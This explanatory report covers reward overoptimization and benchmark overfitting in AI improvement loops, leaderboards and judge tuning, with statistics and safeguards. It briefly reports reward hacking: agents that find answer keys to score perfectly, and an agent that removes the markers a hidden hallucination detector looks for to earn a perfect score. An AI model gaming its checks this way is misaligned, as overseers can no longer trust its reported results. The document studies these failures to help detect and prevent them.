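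In reinforcement learning, such limits arise because an agent can't spend more than all of its time on the best actions. Karwowski and colleagues represent the agent's behavior as a point in a region with flat sides. While the point moves through the interior, optimizing any proxy less than 90 degrees from the true reward increases both. When the point reaches a side, it has to move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen each time the point reaches another side.

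This also gives a rule for when to stop training. A step cannot reduce the true reward if the angle between the step and the proxy, plus the angle between the proxy and the true reward, is less than 90 degrees. In the example, the two rewards are 37 degrees apart. Training first moves straight along the proxy, so the sum is 37 degrees. Once accuracy reaches its maximum, the only remaining direction is 72 degrees from the proxy. The sum is then 109 degrees, so training should stop.

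Karwowski and colleagues prove that early stopping based on this geometry avoids the decline. The developer needs an upper bound on how far the proxy can be from the true reward, which is hard to know for a language model. Training stops while it is still useful if the bound is set too high, and the guarantee no longer holds if it is set too low.

In experiments on small simulated environments, such as grids and branching paths, the true reward eventually fell in 19.3% of cases as optimization of the proxy became stronger. The study generated its rewards at random, so this figure does not estimate how often the same decline occurs in language models. The experiments do show that optimizing a wrong proxy does not always lower the true reward.

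### What newer experiments confirm and revise

The same rise and fall has since appeared with other kinds of scores. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO to give medical advice. A language model scored each answer against written criteria, and that score was the reward. Every 20 steps, a stronger and roughly 20 times more expensive model from another company graded answers to a separate set of medical questions. The score it gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak.

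Yang and colleagues reduced this by leaving out a random part of the criteria at each step, so that no single criterion was always worth exploiting. Leaving out about half of them raised the science score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%, but the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) found a decline in accuracy much earlier in training. A model trained on legal questions started to write longer answers with more citations and legal phrases. On 320 questions held back from training, it gave wrong answers to 141 that it had previously answered correctly, and correct answers to only 4 that it had previously got wrong. In an early check on 84 questions, accuracy fell from 50% at step 15 to 33% at step 45 of 476, while the proxy reward increased.

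The KL divergence at step 45 was only 0.007 nats, compared with about 10 in OpenAI's earlier experiments. The figures may not be comparable, because training software often reports the average KL per token, and the total for a long answer would then be hundreds of times larger. Even so, a fixed KL limit taken from one experiment is not a safe default for another.

Other work suggests that the curve doesn't hold in every case. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every output by the same amount. It still ranks them all correctly, so more selection never does harm. Khalaf and colleagues offer a proof that, under best-of-n, true quality always follows one of four patterns as n increases: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, or a steady fall. They also offer a method to find the best n from outputs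 whose true quality is known.

The proof can't be right for every measure of quality, though it is stated that way. Suppose outputs are good if their score is in the top 0.1%, or between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and bad otherwise. The chance of selecting a good output rises from 40% with one sample to 61% with three, falls to 5% with 50, and rises again to 99% with 5,000. The result should hold when average quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. This may be common, but developers would have to check it.

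Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the proxy's training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence. Beyond a certain K, more selection needs more data to be useful. If data is the limit, doubling the gain means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

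They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score over values of n up to 8,192. The results clearly favor slow, logarithmic growth over growth in proportion to M or √M, but it is less certain that the growth follows √log M rather than log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better.

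Their theory also doesn't explain why true quality falls. It assumes a proxy that makes the best possible use of its data, and with such a proxy, too much selection stops improving true quality but doesn't reduce it. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured must therefore come from how real reward models generalize, not just from a shortage of data.

### When the "true" score is also a model

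Most of these experiments measure true quality with another model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out any difference between the gold model's scores and what people want. Their proxies had the same architecture as the gold model and were trained on its choices, so the two may share errors that a person would notice. If both score confident answers too highly, for example, training could make answers more confident and less accurate while both scores rise. The measured gap would then be too small, and true quality could peak earlier than the gold model's scores do.

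Yang and colleagues used a judge from a different company, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. They point out that a constant bias can't make one judge's curve fall while the other rises. Errors that change as the answers change could, so they also examined the model's answers. Late in training, these had become more uniform and template-like, which supports their explanation. They don't interpret the size of the gap between the judges, which is less informative.

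Answer keys avoid the problem on tasks with definite answers. The declines on GSM8K and the legal questions are therefore important evidence that the effect is real and not an artifact of gold models. Advice and long reports usually have no answer key, and asking people is slow and expensive. Even for Wahi's reference scores for code quality, engineers rated only 15 of the 54 software directories, and a model calibrated to their judgments rated the other 39.

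Gao and colleagues also expected their curves to stop holding if models became able to manipulate the scorer, which the GPT-3 models they tested could not do. An agent that finds the answer key can go from its ordinary success rate to a perfect score at once, and a curve fitted to its earlier results would not predict the jump. Wahi's team now runs agents in sealed environments and adds test cases that no agent can pass legitimately, so a perfect score indicates cheating.

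Those precautions don't help when the reference answers are wrong. In one of Wahi's compliance projects, a data-loading error reversed some of the human reviewers' decisions, and the optimizer deleted correct rules from its instructions to match the reversed decisions.

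## Repeated testing inside an improvement loop

In an improvement loop, a program proposes a change to a prompt, an agent or a model and scores the new version on a benchmark. It keeps the change if the score rises, and the next round starts from the version it kept. Each round is a small best-of-n selection among whole systems.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a loop in which a coding agent edits its own software while its underlying language model stays fixed. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring high scorers with few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The system then scores the new agent and adds it to the archive if the agent can still edit code. Weaker agents stay in the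 archive, so this is looser than keeping only improvements, but high scorers get more descendants and the best scorer is the end product.

Running a whole benchmark every round would be expensive, so the system scores agents in stages. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, a new agent first attempts 10 tasks. If it solves more than 40% of them, it goes on to a set of 50. On SWE-bench Verified, the stages have 10, 60 and 200 tasks. An agent reaches the 200-task stage only if it solves more than 40% of the 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two.

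The best agent on Polyglot solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks, compared with 14.0% for the original agent. On the full benchmark, the figures were 30.7% and 14.2%, so about a third of the apparent gain disappeared. The rest seems real, because an agent that had evolved only on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, and it can't have learned that from Polyglot's tasks.

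### How far luck raises the best score

Suppose a loop produces 20 equally good variants, and the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring variant will appear on average 1.87 × 1.5 = 2.8 points better than it is. The overestimate is 1.5 points with 4 variants and 3.8 with 100.

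Averaging runs divides the noise by the square root of the number of runs, so nine runs of each variant would reduce the overstatement to 0.9 points. On 500 tasks, that takes 90,000 attempts. A developer who only needs an unbiased score for the winning variant can run it once more, which takes 500 attempts, and ignore the run used to choose it.

A loop can also accept harmful changes. Suppose a change lowers the true score by 2 points, and the measured difference between versions has a standard deviation of 2 points. A keep-if-better rule will accept the change 16% of the time, and the measured gain in those cases will average about 1 point. If a loop tried such a change in each of 20 rounds, with new noise every time, it would accept about three of them. The true score would fall by about 6 points, although the log would list each accepted change as an improvement.

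Harmful proposals are common in practice. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' requests (Banking77) and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang also scored the rewrites on 600 questions that the loop never used. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4 to 39% of later rewrites, depending on the setting, improved on the current version.

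In their main experiment, Hu and Tang varied the number of questions used for selection. With 16 questions, the loop's final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the 600 unused questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher. However, they did not see the steady decline from the example above. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the loop's score rose by 12.5 points, while true accuracy fell by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. The decline may not have appeared because a loop that reuses its questions also keeps the current version's lucky score, which new versions then have to beat.

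### Fitting the tasks themselves

More attempts per task reduce the random noise in each variant's score, but the winner may still suit these particular tasks better than others of the same kind. Suppose 20 variants are equally good on average over all such tasks, but their success probabilities p on any one task differ with a standard deviation of 0.15. The table shows how many percentage points the top-scoring variant's score would be above its true average if the average of p(1 − p) is 0.11.

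| Tasks | 1 attempt per task | 10 attempts per task | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| 500 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

If each variant gets 500 attempts, running 500 tasks once each gives a smaller error than running 50 tasks ten times each. On 50 tasks, even unlimited attempts leave an error of 4 points. The 7-point difference between the Darwin Gödel Machine's two Polyglot scores is about as large as expected from choosing the best of many agents on 50 tasks.

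The table covers only accidental fit. A loop that reads the logs of failed attempts can also make changes that help only with those tasks. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents tried to improve other agents, scores rose across 25 runs by an average of 13.1 points on the development tasks and 1.8 points on sealed ones. In nine of those runs, the score rose on the development tasks but fell on the sealed ones.

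In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent could check its methods on six models. Over 34 methods, the error on those models fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model that the agent never saw rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

### Answering many questions from one test set

Statisticians studied this problem before language models could edit their own code. If someone chooses k systems in advance and tests each on the same n tasks, the largest error in their scores grows only with the square root of log k. The error can grow much faster if each new system depends on earlier scores.

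Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers, and a contestant submits 400 sets of random guesses. The best set will score about 55%. If the contestant flips every answer in the sets that scored below half, then takes a majority vote on each question across all 400 sets, the result will score about 69% on these questions but still only 50% on any others. The vote does better on these questions because it combines the small amount of information each score gives about the hidden answers.

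Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout to limit such leaks. The analyst has a training set, and only the algorithm can access the test set. When the analyst asks for a score, the algorithm compares the scores on both sets. If they nearly agree, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test set. If they differ by more than a slightly randomized threshold, it returns the test score with random noise added and counts that answer toward a fixed limit. The noise limits how much any single test item can influence the answers.

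In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a simpler rule for competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. In the example, the contestant would learn nothing new from nearly all of the 400 random submissions. The proof uses the same idea. With a margin of one percentage point, the displayed score can improve only about 100 times, so a short code can describe everything the contestant has learned. This limits how many different systems the feedback could have led to, and with enough test questions, the scores of all of them are probably accurate.

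The worst-case error grows with the cube root of log k, compared with the square root of k for a leaderboard that shows every score. However, the guarantee is too weak to be useful for typical AI benchmarks. According to the formula in the proof, keeping the error within 10 points over 100 submissions, with 95% confidence, would take more than 30,000 tasks. The rule may still help in practice, but it does not protect a loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose agents see the tasks themselves.

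Reusing a test set doesn't always cause much overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image collections researchers had reused for years. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but the models ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each point gained on an old test set corresponded to more than a point on the new one, whereas overfitting would have made later gains on the new set smaller. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images in the new sets.

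Test set size probably explains much of the contrast with improvement loops, many of which select on 10 to 60 tasks. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, so the best of 20 equally good models with accuracies around 75% would appear less than half a percentage point better than it is.

### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Companies can also select the best of many variants by hand. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could privately test several variants on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by its users' votes, and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

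Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names to show the effect of chance. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097. Their simulation of the gain from testing multiple variants is less reliable, because they report about 100 points from 10 variants in the summary but about 50 from 20 in the main text.

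LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores and that the confidence intervals of the two identical models overlap. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain shrinks as the published model collects new votes. It also said any company may test several variants, under a policy public since March 2024. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to label the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes.

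The operators are right that identical models can easily score 17 points apart by chance, but this same variation creates a bias when someone chooses the highest score. With confidence intervals as wide as those in the experiment, the top scorer among 27 equally good variants would appear about 20 points too good. New votes reduce this bias. If a model gets 3,000 votes in testing and 9,000 afterwards, a quarter of the bias remains in the score based on all 12,000 votes.

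New votes do not remove the advantage of choosing the variant that best suits the site's voters, and that variant may not be the best model for other uses. Publishing every private score would show how strong the selection was. The programmer Simon Willison criticized the operators' first reply for avoiding this issue.

### Accepted updates that make a system worse

Even a benchmark with no noise can lead an improvement loop in the wrong direction if the score leaves something out. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a score with a time limit. For example, a program might be able to solve all ten tasks in a benchmark, but too slowly for the limit. If each update makes it fast on one task and unable to solve another, its score rises while the number of tasks it can solve falls.

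| Accepted updates | Solved within the time limit | Solved with unlimited time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that accepts every update that raises the timed score accepts all five, and the program ends up solving half as many tasks. The proof doesn't assume any cheating or measurement error. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss.

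The proof shows that such a decline is possible, but not that it is common. A program that solves a task within the time limit would also solve it with unlimited time, so the true score can never fall below the timed score. When the timed score is high, the true score therefore has little room to fall unnoticed.

A loop that selects on pass@10 has a similar blind spot, but without that limit. It can repeat the trade-off from the earlier mixed benchmark in every round, doubling p on the hard half of the tasks and lowering it by 0.1 on the easy half.

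| Accepted updates | p on easy tasks | p on hard tasks | pass@10 | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 55% | 30.5% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 59% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 66% | 22% |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 77% | 19% |

The loop would record three clear improvements, but a user who makes only one attempt would succeed less and less often.

### Tuning a judge and paying for extra calls

Developers can also run an improvement loop on the grader. Wahi spent six rounds rewriting the instructions for a language model that rated 54 directories of code, and measured how often its score exactly matched the reference score. Stricter definitions, caps on the score for known faults and a checking step did not help, and agreement fell from 46.3% at the start to 42.6% after five rounds. In the sixth round, Wahi required the model to write its reasons before its score, and agreement rose to 51.9%.

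Wahi concludes that restricting how a judge answers works better than telling it what to value, but the differences between versions could easily be luck. Agreement ranged from 42.6% to 51.9%, a difference of five directories out of 54, and the last version beat the first by three. Agreement was 80% on the 15 directories used for tuning, so it must have been only about 41% on the other 39. Overfitting is one explanation. Another is that engineers rated the 15 tuning directories and a model rated the rest, in which case the judge may simply have agreed more with people than with that model.

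Some gains come from additional computing. One of the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements was to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best, so the new agent's pass@1 partly measures the effect of retries. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate better design from extra computing. They used one loop to improve the prompts of a single agent and another to improve those of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic. All the agents ran on the same small Qwen model, and both loops had the same total number of model calls.

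On 134 unseen household tasks in a text-based simulator, the original agent completed 65.7%, the improved single agent 75.4% and the team 76.9%. The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed and failed seven that the single agent solved (p = 0.80), while using 1.8 times as many calls per task. The study therefore provides no evidence that the team justified its extra calls. A benefit is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rate between the team and the single agent runs from about −4 to +7 points.

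### What different safeguards detect

| Safeguard | What it catches or prevents | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed tasks that the loop never uses | Lucky winners and changes that fit only the loop's own tasks | Tricks that work on the whole benchmark |
| Fresh tasks, written after development | The same, and memorized answers | A real gain or loss, if old and new tasks differ in difficulty |
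| Significance gate | Apparent gains that are probably noise | Fitting to reused tasks |
| Limits on queries or feedback | Gradual leaking of the test set | Faults in the tasks or the grader |
| Second grader outside the loop | Tricks that fool only the first grader | Errors that both graders share |

Sealed tasks give the most information for their cost. Hu and Tang scored the first and last versions from their loops on 64 unused questions, which added only a tenth to the cost of a loop with 16 questions. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error in that gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. Sealed tasks can also confirm real progress. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a loop used 24 tasks to improve a research agent's prompts, and the average score on 500 sealed tasks about other topics rose from 0.702 to 0.781.

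A very small sealed set is much less useful. Wahi cites a gain of 10.5 points on 19 sealed cases as evidence of real improvement, but that is a difference of two cases. Sealed tasks also resemble the loop's tasks, so knowledge of the benchmark can raise scores on both. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) describes agents that scored almost perfectly on sealed tasks because a stronger model had written such knowledge into their software.

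Testing on fresh tasks can reveal whether a system has memorized answers. *VERSE* (2026) developed its agents on tasks released up to February 2026 and tested them on tasks released in March. Running the old and new versions of a system on the same fresh tasks keeps a change in task difficulty from being mistaken for a change in the system.

A significance gate limits the chance of accepting a useless change in any one round, but over many rounds some will still pass, for the same reason that repeated monitoring produces false alarms. On a small benchmark, a gate also blocks real improvements. With 16 tasks, a one-sided paired test at the 5% level accepts a change only if it raises the score by at least five tasks, or 31 points. Hu and Tang tried this test and two other rules, and over whole runs none beat simply keeping any change that raised the score. On TREC, the paired test missed 7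 to 12 points of real improvement. A larger selection set was more effective on TREC but didn't help on GSM8K.

Limiting feedback prevents some overfitting but doesn't measure how much remains. *VERSE* shows its optimizer the validation score and which tasks a change fixed or broke, but not the tasks themselves. Hiding the grader reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked their loop to stop an agent from making up results for tools it had never run. They hid the code that detected made-up results because cheating was more frequent when the agent could see it. After two changes, one agent still earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector looked for.

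An additional grader can expose such tricks. In *SpecBench* (2026), coding agents scored close to the maximum on the tests they were optimizing for, while their scores on a hidden set of tests varied widely. This works only if developers keep the additional grader's results out of the loop, because a loop that selects on both scores will start to fit both graders.
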